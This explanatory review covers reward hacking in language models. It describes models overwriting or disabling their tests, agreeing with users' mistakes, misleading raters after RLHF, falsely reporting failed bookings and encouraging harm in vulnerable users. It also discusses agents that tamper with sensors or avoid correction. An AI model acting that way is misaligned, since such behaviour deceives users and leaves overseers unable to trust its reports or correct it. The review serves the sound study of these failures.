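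If wrong programs cause only local damage, that damage should appear on problems that resemble the leaky ones. Zhang looked at 47 held-out problems whose original tests were leaky. The model trained on the extra tests scored 1.60 points higher on them, but five problems accounted for most of the difference, and the difference reversed with the DeepSeek model. Zhang therefore treats this result as exploratory, and it neither supports nor refutes the idea of local damage.

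The models also made these errors before training, and the tests failed to correct them. Zhang took 11 of the persistent leaks and had the untrained models write new programs for the same problems. In 9 of the 11 cases, the characteristic wrong output was at least as common before training as afterwards among programs that passed the original tests and failed the extra ones. The share of reward going to such programs was also near its long-run level from the first training steps.

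The wrong programs that passed the tests survived because GRPO reinforces every passing program in a group equally, so the update doesn't favour the correct one. The model's other skills can improve while its mistaken approach to one problem stays the same. The tests are the model's only feedback from reality during this training, so training longer on the same tests would provide no new evidence against the mistake.

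### When one trick works everywhere

If scattered gaps are harmless because each can be exploited on only one problem, a trick that works on every problem should do much more damage. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task where such a trick is available. The model must combine given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. It can edit both the file for its solution and the file containing the test. The training reward depends only on whether the test passes. A separate exact check, not used in training, shows whether the arithmetic is right.

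Eight models went straight into reinforcement learning on this task. Six improved at the arithmetic and did not learn to cheat, even though they had the same access to the test. The other two learned to cheat, and one of them, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, eventually cheated on about 60 per cent of the problems. It did so by changing the target to a number it could reach, without altering the test.

Khalifa and colleagues then took the models that hadn't learned to cheat and trained them to imitate solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini before the reinforcement learning. They collected about 16,000 solutions and kept those that passed the test. As mentioned earlier, 1.2 per cent of the examples contained cheating, because o4-mini had occasionally cheated when it couldn't find a solution and those attempts passed the test. Qwen2.5-7B began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and by the end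 it cheated on 96.3 per cent of the problems, always by disabling the test. Llama-3.1-8B, with the same preparation, hardly cheated at all.

The models that took up cheating either stopped improving at the arithmetic or got worse at it. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) reports a later experiment on the same task, in which a model trained only on the test's verdict also quickly learned to exploit the test. The cheating spread beyond this task too. Khalifa and colleagues then gave Qwen2.5-Coder-7B a standard set of programming problems, showing it up to three of the tests for each. A judging model classed 41 per cent of the solutions that passed those visible tests as cheating, compared with 4 per cent before any of this training. Qwen now usually cheated by writing the expected answers into the program.

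Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, gave two small models the ability to overwrite their tests on harder programming problems, without suggesting that they use it. The reward was 0.5 for a program that compiled and another 3 for passing every test. In the first ten or so steps, the models often replaced the tests with their own, but their programs failed those too. For the next fifteen steps, they mostly tried to solve the problems, with little success. Then they went back to replacing the tests, this time with code that checked nothing, which soon became the dominant behavior in training. The same sequence appeared with five different random seeds.

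By the end, Phi-4-mini cheated on 99.9 per cent of test problems when it could overwrite the tests. When Wu and Tang took that ability away, it solved 1.2 per cent of the problems, compared with 15.2 per cent for the same model trained without it. The damage was smaller on HumanEval, a set of easier programming problems, where it scored 57.3 per cent and the other version scored 68.2 per cent. Part of the gap may therefore be skill that the model never gained, since it had stopped practising on hard problems.

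Wu and Tang attributed the models' return to cheating to earning too little reward from honest solutions. On easier problems, Phi-4-mini solved enough that it never went back to cheating, though the weaker Llama model did. When they limited how many correct solutions could count in each update, cheating took over sooner at lower limits. Being able to earn reward honestly seems to give a model some protection against cheating.

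These experiments suggest why the gaps in Zhang's tests did so little harm. A model that disables its tests, by contrast, earns full reward on every problem, however hard, so every problem reinforces the same behavior. Khalifa and colleagues' six honest models could also have used a universal trick, but as with the planted triggers, a model has to produce the trick before training can reinforce it. A few examples of cheating in the earlier data make a model more likely to do so.

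### What do engineers remove?

Developers don't usually leave a model in Wu and Tang's situation. Those who see cheating tend to close the loophole, so the success of training runs may be partly due to their repairs. *Kevin* (2025) describes training a model to write kernels, small programs for graphics processors. The team's first, smaller models often copied or called the existing reference program instead of writing a new one. On difficult tasks, these attempts were probably the only ones that earned any reward, so training strongly reinforced them. The team switched to a stronger starting model. When that model also found a way to skip the hard part, they tightened the check to give zero to any program that relied on the original library's functions.

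The best way to stop a model from overwriting its tests is to deny it permission to change them, which Wu and Tang point out is generally easier than correcting its behaviour afterwards. In the arithmetic task, Khalifa and colleagues found that with the cheating examples removed from the preliminary training, cheating stayed near zero and the true success rate reached about 78 per cent, the best result of any method they compared. Telling the model during training not to touch the test also suppressed cheating, but its honest success fell sharply, to zero with the stricter wording.

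Gaps in ordinary tests are much harder to close. When Rajan had a language model write new tests to block known exploits, 61.9 per cent of the tests that gave a clear result also rejected the correct fix. Engineers spent 404 hours repairing or removing tasks before the release of SWE-bench Pro V2, a harder benchmark, but Rajan's attacker still fooled the tests on 23 of 100 sampled tasks. Such repairs can't explain Zhang's result, because nobody fixed the original tests during that experiment. They are more relevant to why large training runs don't usually end like Phi-4-mini's, but the engineers' contribution there is hard to measure because developers rarely publish the runs that went wrong.

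### How much did the reward teach?

All of these explanations assume that the model learned to program from the reward, but some of the improvement may have come from the pretrained model itself. Gupta and Joshi describe the experiment that made researchers worry about this. In "Spurious Rewards", Shao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems with rewards assigned at random. Its score on a standard test rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so the gain had to come from somewhere else.

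Models from the Llama and OLMo families improved little or got worse under the same training, and the Qwen model's gains largely vanished on a newer competition, AIME 2025. Shao and colleagues suggest that clipping, the usual limit on the size of each update, happens to favour whatever the model already does often. The Qwen model often reasons by writing out code, which works well for it on mathematics. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) likewise attributes the effect of such training mostly to a change in how varied the model's answers are.

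Other researchers suspect that the Qwen model had already seen the test. When they gave it the first 60 per cent of each problem, it completed 54.6 per cent of them from memory, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) compares correct rewards with random rewards, reversed rewards, and rewards for matching a wrong answer that the model often gives. According to Gupta and Joshi, only correct rewards produced stable gains on a test that the model could not have seen. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the recall of memorised answers to particular layers of the model. The cause is still disputed, partly because the studies used different models and settings.

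Zhang's experiment compared two imperfect rewards but did not include a version trained with random rewards. If most of the 2-point gain came from the pretrained model, the two versions would have finished close together whatever their tests accepted. The small gap between them would then be weak evidence of how much faulty tests matter.

Rad and colleagues' programming experiment is somewhat reassuring. Their model barely improved when the test results were uninformative, so most of the learning in that experiment came from the reward. But it used a different model and different problems, so a random-reward version of Zhang's own experiment would be better evidence.

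### Skill and cheating at the frontier

Stronger models have more skill to earn rewards honestly, and they are also better at finding loopholes. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, measured both in the same games. They gave twelve models 21 text-based games and a set of files to explore, and planted ways to cheat, such as a file containing the answer or a bug in the game's code. Software recorded every use of a planted shortcut, so nobody had to judge whether a model had cheated. The cheating rate is the share of sessions, each of three games, in which the model cheated at least once. The honest win rate counts only games without cheating. Five of the models show the range:

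| Model | Sessions with cheating | Honest win rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 8.5% | 52.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9.5% | 58.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20.2% | 55.8% |
| GLM-5.1 | 25.9% | 56.9% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 9.0% | 39.6% |

Skill and cheating rates are only weakly correlated here. The correlation is about 0.3 across all twelve models and about 0.1 without Gemma, the weakest player. Claude Sonnet 4.6 won the most honest games and was among the models that cheated least, while GLM-5.1 won almost as many and cheated nearly three times as often.

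Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, applied the method to 89 realistic command-line tasks. They added a folder containing each task's reference solution and tests, with a note explaining what the files were for, and recorded whether the agent opened them. With no instruction about cheating, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol opened at least one of the files in 34.5 per cent of its runs. A general warning to avoid unintended solutions lowered this to 15.9 per cent, and a hint about an information leak to 5.7 per cent. When told not to open solution or test files, the model never did.

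Gemini 3.1 Pro behaved very differently. It cheated more often after the general warning (59.8 per cent) than with no warning (47.7 per cent), and it still cheated 16.3 per cent of the time when it was banned from reading the folder. Counting an opened file as cheating is also a broad measure. In one run, Claude Opus 5 reported that it had read the reference solution and offered to redo the task without it. But the software would miss any shortcut that the researchers hadn't planted.

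For four of these frontier models, how often they cheat depends heavily on the benchmark. Each cheated on between 78 and 100 per cent of the tasks in ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the instructions and an honest solution can't pass. None exceeded 2 per cent on EvilGenie, another benchmark for cheating, so a single honesty score would hide most of this variation.

In both studies with planted shortcuts, models generally cheated more on harder tasks. This fits Wu and Tang's finding that cheating returns when honest reward is scarce, and it makes rising skill only partly reassuring. A model that programs better has less need to cheat on a given task, but developers tend to give better models harder tasks, on which honest success is scarce again.

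## What do models learn when the checker is a person?

Models trained on people's judgements learn to give answers that people like. This usually makes them more useful, but people also like answers that agree with them or sound well supported, whether or not the answers are right. A model can exploit raters' liking for agreement whenever a user has expressed an opinion, so this flaw can affect many more answers than a gap in one programming exercise's tests.

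There is good evidence that RLHF can strengthen a model's tendency to agree with people. The evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead the people who check them is weaker, because another team found serious faults in the best-known experiment.

### How a rater's error reaches the policy

Sycophancy is the habit of endorsing what a user believes or wants to hear, even when it is wrong, and it begins with the raters. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarises work by Sharma and colleagues, who analysed existing preference data and found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views.

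Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found the same preference in experiments with 1,604 people. In one of them, 800 people talked with a chatbot about a real quarrel from their own lives. Some used a version that affirmed what they had done, and the rest used one that did not. Those who were affirmed rated the answers about 9 per cent higher for quality, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. They also ended up 25 per cent more convinced that they had been in the right and 10 per cent less willing to make amends.

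Deployed models already behave like the affirming version. Cheng and colleagues gave eleven of them 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers had been judged in the wrong by other users. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of cases. Reddit votes don't settle who was morally wrong, but the disagreement is some evidence that the models are lenient.

A reward model learns such preferences because it is trained to predict them. Suppose that 60 per cent of the time, raters prefer an answer that agrees with a user's mistake to one that corrects it. Under the usual formula for fitting a reward model, the agreeing answer then scores higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The fitting process does not show whether the raters were rewarding truth or agreement.

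Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out what happens next. With the usual penalty for straying from the starting model π₀, the best policy is

π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) e^(β r(x, y)),

where β sets how strongly training pursues the reward relative to the penalty. In the example, each unit of β multiplies the odds of agreeing by 1.5. A model that agreed with the mistake 20 per cent of the time before training would do so 27 per cent of the time at β = 1, 65 per cent at β = 5 and 94 per cent at β = 10. A mild preference among raters has become a nearly fixed habit in the model. If the starting model never agrees with that mistake, there is nothing to amplify, as with the planted triggers.

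To see how often reward models favour agreement, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a user's wrong belief to each. They collected 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers per question and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. When the team drew many answers from a model and kept the highest-scoring one, agreement became more common on those questions and less common on the others. RLHF can therefore teach a model either to correct people or to flatter them, depending on which the reward model favours. Overall, though, a model that had been through full RLHF agreed with users' mistakes more often than its predecessor.

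Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. This requires a detector for such agreement, and they point out that it would also make errors, which training might exploit.

Other rater errors come from unstable judgements. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose between pairs of AI answers and then explain each choice. Four times per person, the explanation page secretly showed the rejected answer in place of the chosen one. People noticed only 9 per cent of these swaps, and many justified the answer they had rejected. One person picked a sound explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the rejected answer as "specific and accurate" although it called Lucifer a planet. This suggests that many preferences are weak enough for people to drop them without noticing, but it doesn't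 mean that 91 per cent of preference labels are wrong, since nobody swaps the answers in ordinary rating work.

Wu then trained reward models on data with some labels deliberately reversed. Reversing 10 per cent lowered the reward model's accuracy by only 0.9 points, which a routine quality check would probably miss. Reversing the labels on the closest 30 per cent of comparisons nearly destroyed what the reward model learned, while reversing them on the clearest 30 per cent left most of it intact. People are presumably least reliable on the close comparisons. When the labels were pure noise, the reward model's scores still weren't random, because it gave higher scores to longer answers.

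### Do models learn to mislead their raters?

A model that agrees with a user's mistake repeats an error the user already holds. It would be worse if training taught models to persuade careful raters of new errors. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens on two tasks with right answers.

In the reading task, the model answered each question on a passage of about 5,000 tokens by choosing one of two answers and arguing for it. Several people without a time limit had already settled which answer was right. In the programming task, the model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct if it passed all the problem's tests, 34 on average.

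Wen and colleagues trained one small model for each task with RLHF. For reading, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on arguments about such passages and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two models. For programming, they had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they first watched how people check programs. People wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the team rewarded any program that passed its problem's two easiest tests. This reward agreed with people's verdicts (correlation 0.59) almost as well as people agreed with each other (0.63).

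The researchers then recruited 35 freelancers to judge the reading answers and 10 students to judge the programs. The evaluators had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program, and earned more for correct verdicts. They could consult the passage or, for programs, write and run their own tests. They didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong answers accepted, before → after |
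|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Real correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so it compares how convincing the two sets of wrong answers were. The evaluators put slightly more effort into checking the programs written after training, spending 558 seconds on them against 540 for the earlier ones and writing slightly more tests.

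The wrong answers had become harder to catch. Before RLHF, the reading model might switch from defending one answer to defending the other partway through. Afterwards it argued consistently, and it invented statistics and quotations that evaluators found convincing. The programs written after RLHF had fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so the evaluators gave up reading them and relied on their own tests, which the wrong programs often passed. In one case, an evaluator accepted a program that passed only 26.8 per cent of the full test suite. The earlier model's program passed 58.3 per cent, but it was clearly laid out and its error was easy to find.

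When Wen and colleagues trained with true correctness as the reward, the models improved at the tasks and misled people far less often. They also tested a detector based on a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a deliberately sabotaged model, but it did little better than guessing on their own models.

### A disputed result

The paper's importance rested on its claim that misleading behaviour had emerged from normal training practice. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute that claim in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*. They had meant to build on the experiment, but noticed that their copy of the reading model gave the same letter on about 98 per cent of questions.

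The code turned out to cut each passage down to a few hundred tokens. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the cut passages with the originals, and it judged that 86 to 88 per cent of the questions could no longer be answered. The reward models were given only the question, the two answers and the argument. The policy couldn't determine which answer was right and the reward model couldn't check it, so training could only make the arguments sound more convincing.

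They then repeated the reading experiment that used the general reward model, with three changes. They gave both models the full passage, replaced the original model with a newer one, and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed around 50. When they brought back the cut passages but kept the other changes, accuracy remained near chance but did not fall as the reward rose, so the original pattern also depended on the older model or the way it was prompted.

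This replication is also limited, because it covered one of the three cases and included no new human evaluators. The programming experiment had milder faults. Its code cut short about a third of the problem descriptions and capped program length, which may have encouraged dense programs that people find hard to read. The version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, adds that its authors would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the programming result.

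Wen's team replies on the same page that popular training software commonly cuts long inputs short, and that companies with less computing power than the leading laboratories may do the same. They say they deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model because real raters with limited time can't check a long source either. They stand by their claim that the behaviour was unintended, but accept that intent is a matter of degree.

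The critics seem right that the reading experiment doesn't show how often ordinary RLHF misleads raters. It does show that people accept more wrong answers from a model that has learned only to sound right, even with the passage in front of them. The corrected run suggests that the outcome depends on whether the policy can find the truth and the reward model can recognise it. When both were true, the best way to earn reward was to be right. Models that could overwrite their own tests also went back to cheating mainly when honest solutions earned too little reward.

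Wen's defence is also reasonable when applied to future work. A person can't read 5,000 tokens carefully in three minutes, and developers are asking people to rate longer and harder work. More raters will then judge work without having read all the relevant text, like the reward model that didn't have the passage.

Item 20 of Yudkowsky's list, on the regular errors that raters make, describes the failed version well, though he was writing about alignment and both of these tasks concern facts.

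### When the rater is also the user

Chandna and colleagues do not dispute that training on feedback from users, rather than paid raters, gives models an incentive to mislead people. Such training has already caused trouble in a deployed product, the April 2025 update of GPT-4o. In an earlier paper, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by another language model.

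The experiments began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training, and used four kinds of conversation. In one, a user asked the model to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. The user couldn't see the failure and tended to give a bad rating if the model mentioned it. The model learned to report that the booking had succeeded. In another, users asked for support in harmful habits and rewarded the model for giving it. The model began giving that support within a few rounds of training.

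Not all users would reward a chatbot for encouraging harmful behaviour, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy-style conversations with users who mostly rewarded good advice. Only 2 per cent rewarded harmful encouragement, and their background descriptions portrayed them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to identify these users and encourage their harmful behaviour, while giving everyone else proper advice. The same thing happened when cues other than gullibility distinguished the two groups.

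This policy earns the most reward because each group gets what it rates highly. It is also hard to detect. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, the model trained with 2 per cent vulnerable users scored the same as before training. An evaluator who sampled conversations at random would mostly see good advice.

The team's countermeasures had mixed results. Mixing in ordinary safety data, even as 75 per cent of the training examples, reduced the harmful behaviour only a little, though it improved scores on the standard tests. The team also used another model to filter out harmful conversations before training. In the booking task, this stopped the trained model from lying about bookings, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. The filter often missed this.

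Paid raters are harder to target in this way. A model normally has no information about the person who will rate its answer, so it can learn only what works on raters on average. Williams and colleagues note an exception for raters who hold the conversation themselves, since their messages give the model information about them. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that a model becomes more sycophantic if the person who wrote the question also rates the answers, but this has not yet been tested.

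The study used simulated users, and the team concede that some of the feedback was unrealistic. The 2 per cent result is the most worrying because it depends on only a small minority of users giving this kind of feedback. Nobody knows how large that minority is on real products.

### How easily can a model persuade people?

A model would gain little by trying to persuade people if they were hard to persuade. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested how persuasive AI systems and humans were in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In most of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it with an AI system or a human persuader.

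The AI systems shifted opinions 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters did. Four of the debaters were world champions, and all had researched the issues in advance and competed for cash prizes. The AI systems were still more persuasive after the debaters were coached by the AI system that had beaten them. In a separate test with real money, Claude Opus 4.6 increased donations to a charity by more than three times as much as professional fundraisers did.

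The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. The AI systems wrote about 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without these limits and about 12 with them. The total number of claims was a better predictor of how far opinions moved than the number of accurate claims. People were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether they felt their partner had made things up.

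Five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to a level too small to detect.

These experiments don't show that training against raters produces such persuasion, because the researchers instructed the models to persuade. Changing an opinion on policy is also different from getting a wrong answer past somebody whose job is to check it. But the experiments do show that a model can convince people with many claims that nobody has time to check. Wu's reward models also drifted towards longer answers even when the labels contained no information. Limiting the length of answers might therefore protect raters somewhat, though Hackenburg and colleagues did not test this on people checking for correctness.

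### People and programs compared

The table treats reward models separately, because they share some properties with people and some with programs.

| | Program that runs tests | Person | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where do errors come from? | Missing cases, wrong expected outputs, files that the policy can edit | Too little time or knowledge, and a liking for agreement and confidence | Its raters' errors, plus its own guesses about unfamiliar answers |
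| Do they vary by person and time? | Hardly, apart from accidents such as timeouts | Yes, between raters and for the same rater on different days | No, until somebody retrains it |
| Can developers rerun and inspect it? | Yes | They can ask again, but the answer may change and the stated reasons may not be the real ones | They can rerun it, but they learn its biases mainly by testing it |
| What does a repair cost? | Engineering time for each faulty test, after which the repair lasts | More time or expertise for every answer, now and in future | New ratings and retraining, or a penalty for a known bias |
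| Does gaming leave a trace? | Usually, because anybody can run the saved program against better tests | Often only an approving verdict, until somebody checks the answer again | A rising score, which looks like progress |

Checking by people takes much more time than checking by computer. Wen and colleagues needed about 150 hours of people's time for their study of 250 questions per task. A computer can rerun a test suite on 250 programs in a tiny fraction of that time.

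The bottom row may matter most for oversight. Developers often catch a bad reward by reading a few of the model's answers, but Wen and colleagues point out that answers that fool raters may also fool developers, since both are human. In Wu's experiment, reversing half the labels produced a reward model that was useless for choosing between answers, yet the top score it gave rose steadily as it had more answers to choose from.

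Replacing raters with a judging model solves only some of these problems. Developers can rerun the judge cheaply, but text can still sway it. Wu had models choose between two answers and then pressed them to change their minds. The typical model gave in about 91 per cent of the time, even though most models had objected when calmly but wrongly told that they had chosen the other answer.

### Are these the same phenomenon?

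Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, argue that flattering replies and programs that pass weak tests result from the same process. In their account, every checker compresses a complicated goal into a simple score, so some good answers and some bad ones get the same score. Training then pushes the model towards whichever high-scoring answers are easiest to produce. The paper places both behaviours on a single scale that runs from exploiting superficial features of an answer to tampering with the tests.

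Much of the evidence supports the view that models can game human checkers as they game automatic ones. In both cases, gaming arises only if the policy sometimes produces the behaviour and the checker favours it. Wen's programming experiment links the two directly. The model was rewarded for passing two easy automatic tests, and its programs went on to fool people who checked them in much the same way, by writing easy tests of their own.

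An explanation that comes with a program doesn't affect the result of running a test suite, but it does partly affect a person's verdict. The same is true of models used as judges, because they also read an answer instead of running it. People can be fooled about what happened as well as what it means, like the people who rated a robot gripper from a camera view in which it only appeared to hold the object.

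Persuasion can also change the checker, whereas a test suite that misses a case keeps missing the same one. Cheng's participants left the conversation more convinced that they had been right, so they would presumably judge the next answer about their quarrel differently. This makes persuasion somewhat like overwriting a test, though the effects that Hackenburg and colleagues measured mostly wore off.

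A person who has been fooled may later find out, which a test suite never does by itself. The traveller whose booking failed will discover it at the airport at the latest. In principle, this discovery could help correct the model. But the traveller gave the thumbs-up during the conversation, and the later discovery can affect training only if somebody records it and connects it with the original answer. With some errors, no later event reveals the mistake. The user whom the model talked out of a trip may remember the conversation as good advice.

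## Can a learner tamper with the instruments that report to it?

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots on people's judgements of short video clips. One robot that was supposed to grasp objects instead learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the team fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the human judges estimate depth.

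*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes the training method, a form of RLHF. People compared pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and usually chose within three to five seconds. To allow for mistakes, the researchers fitted the reward model on the assumption that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time. People also kept comparing new clips throughout training, so they could reject a trick that fooled only the reward model. Neither precaution helps against an illusion that consistently fools the people as well.

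This was a simple case of measurement tampering, which means changing what an instrument reports without changing what it is meant to measure. The robot only had to try the pose by chance and earn approval for it. It never touched the camera and didn't need to know it existed. Theorists had already asked what a learner would do if it had full control over its instruments.

### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau put a program called the delusion box between an agent and the world. Everything the world sends passes through the box before the agent observes it. At first the box passes everything on unchanged, but at each step the agent can set it to show anything.

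The agents in this thought experiment are idealised. Each one considers every computable world that fits its observations so far, which no real machine could do, and picks the action with the highest expected score. Four versions differ in what they try to maximise:

| Agent | What it maximises | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward signal in its observations | Yes, to set the reward to its maximum |
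| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal defined by its observations, the sooner the better | Yes, to show itself the goal |
| Prediction-seeking | The number of correct predictions of its next observation | Yes, to feed itself a predictable sequence |
| Knowledge-seeking | How much it can rule out about which world it is in | Not consistently |

The reward-seeking agent assigns probability P to the box's existence and expects an average reward of r̄ from honest work if the box exists, where rewards run from 0 to 1. Its expected reward is at least P if it uses the box and at most P r̄ + (1 − P) if it doesn't. The upper bound assumes that honest work earns full reward if there is no box. Using the box therefore has the higher expected reward whenever P exceeds 1/(2 − r̄). If r̄ is 0.5, the agent will use the box once it is more than two-thirds sure that the box exists, if not sooner.

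The goal-seeking agent will use the box at a much lower P, because each step of delay halves the value of its goal. If reaching the goal takes ten steps and faking it takes three observations, the agent uses the box once P exceeds 2⁻⁷, which is less than 1 per cent.

The prediction-seeking agent matters most for the belief–value asymmetry because its score depends only on accuracy. It can make the box show only zeros and predict every one. A model in pretraining can't do this because it learns from a fixed collection of text. But a learner that acts on the world it predicts can lower its predictive loss by making the world, or its view of the world, easier to predict.

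The knowledge-seeking agent has little use for observations that it wrote itself, because it can't learn anything from them about the world beyond the box. Ring and Orseau argue this for a version that already knows its environment, and expect similar behavior from a version that is still learning. They give arguments for these conclusions but don't present them as theorems.

### Two places to tamper

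A reward depends on the program that computes it and on the information that program receives. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) treats tampering with each as a separate problem. An agent tampers with the program if it rewrites the code or stops people from correcting it. A self-driving car tampers with the input if it exploits a fault in its satellite receiver to appear to be at its destination instead of driving there.

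Both differ from gaming a badly designed reward, where the agent finds a situation that the program scores too highly but leaves the program and its inputs alone. A model games the reward when its wrong program passes a weak test suite, and tampers when it overwrites the tests. The robot's hand is a borderline case. Everitt and colleagues accept that the relation between a scene and its picture varies in normal use, such as when an agent turns its head, and they count a change as tampering only if it goes beyond the range the designers intended.

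Researchers use causal diagrams to work out when an agent has a reason to tamper. Each diagram has points for the agent's actions, the states of the world and the rewards, with arrows from causes to effects. The designers want the agent to earn its reward by a path from its action to the state of the world, and then to the reward. If the agent can alter the reward program, a second path runs from its action to the later version of the program, and then to the later reward. If it can alter the sensor, a path runs from its action to the sensor's response, then to the observation, then to the reward. An agent can have a reason to influence something only if that thing lies on a path from one of its actions to a reward. The diagram can therefore rule out a reason to tamper, but it can't prove that one exists, because an arrow shows only a possible influence.

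A small grid world illustrates both problems. The agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area, and the designers want diamonds there. Some tiles switch the reward for a rock or a diamond between −1 and +1 when the agent stands on them. An ordinary reward-maximiser sets both rewards to +1 and pushes both kinds of object into the goal area. In another version, the reward program uses only the agent's camera image, and the agent can add fake diamonds to that image. It then gets the most reward by filling the view with fake diamonds and walking to the goal area.

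A designer can remove the agent's reason to rewrite its reward program by having it judge all its plans by the current program, including plans for a time when the program will have changed. But the agent may then avoid having the program corrected. In the grid world, the program at first mistakenly rewards rocks instead of diamonds, and meeting the user corrects the mistake. An agent that foresees how the correction would change its later behaviour avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. An agent that plans as if its current program will last has no reason to avoid the user, and it gathers diamonds as intended.

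To address sensor tampering, Everitt and colleagues develop Bill Hibbard's 2012 proposal to compute the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of from its latest observation. The agent in the grid world saw the real diamonds before it covered its lens, and it can clear the lens later, so training a model to predict future observations encourages the model to track where the diamonds really are. Under this rule, the agent gets no reward for a fake picture, provided that the reward program interprets the agent's beliefs correctly and observations sometimes reveal how the task is going.

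The proposal relies on the agent's knowledge to protect its reward, so the agent's beliefs must be mostly right. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* accepts this condition and points out that an agent with a poor model will fail in simpler ways than tampering. It may shoot itself if it mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer. It is harder to say whether an agent that predicts its sensors accurately must also have accurate beliefs about the world they measure.

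### A good prediction of a bad camera

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explore this question with an imaginary vault that holds a diamond. The vault has too many sensors and mechanisms for its owners to operate, so an AI system runs it. One part of the system predicts what a camera will show next, given what it shows now and a possible sequence of actions. People judge whether the predicted videos look good, another model learns to imitate their judgements, and the system searches for the actions whose predicted video looks best.

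Suppose the search finds two plans. In one, the mechanisms stop a thief. In the other, the thief takes the diamond, but the camera still shows it because the plan tampered with the camera. For both plans, the predictor assigns a probability of 0.99 to a picture with the diamond in place, and the camera then shows that picture, so the predictor's loss is −log 0.99, or about 0.01. People who see only the predicted videos can't tell the plans apart, so the search may choose either.

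More training won't help the predictor, because its beliefs about the camera are accurate and its loss measures nothing else. Yudkowsky's point that reality hits back at wrong predictions doesn't apply here, because the predictor made no wrong prediction.

Christiano and colleagues think the predictor would still "know" about the theft, since it could hardly predict what the camera would show without representing the interference somewhere. That is plausible while the predictor is predicting whether a complicated plan will succeed, but less so once a fixed image has replaced the camera's view. The image no longer depends on the room, so a predictor could stop tracking the room without raising its loss. Christiano and colleagues accept that a real predictor might rely partly on simple correlations, and they use a simplified model of its reasoning as a test case.

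Even if the model has the knowledge, people still have to extract it. The obvious method is to train an extra part of the model, a reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in place. People can supply the right answers only for situations they fully understand, and two different reporters would answer all of those questions correctly. One translates the predictor's knowledge into human terms. The other predicts what a person would conclude from watching the video, so it is wrong whenever the video would fool a person. If the training answers contain human mistakes, the second reporter fits them better because it reproduces those mistakes.

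This resembles Yudkowsky's argument about aims, in which two systems behave alike on every training case but differently afterwards. Here the disagreement is about a fact, whether a diamond is in a room. The predictor may well be right about the diamond, but training doesn't determine whether the reporter will pass that on.

More cameras would make the deception harder. Christiano and colleagues recommend independent sensors but don't want to depend on them, because a sophisticated enough plan might defeat every sensor. They also think it is dangerous to need more and more sensors to protect the diamond from your own security system.

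### Testing detectors on faked measurements

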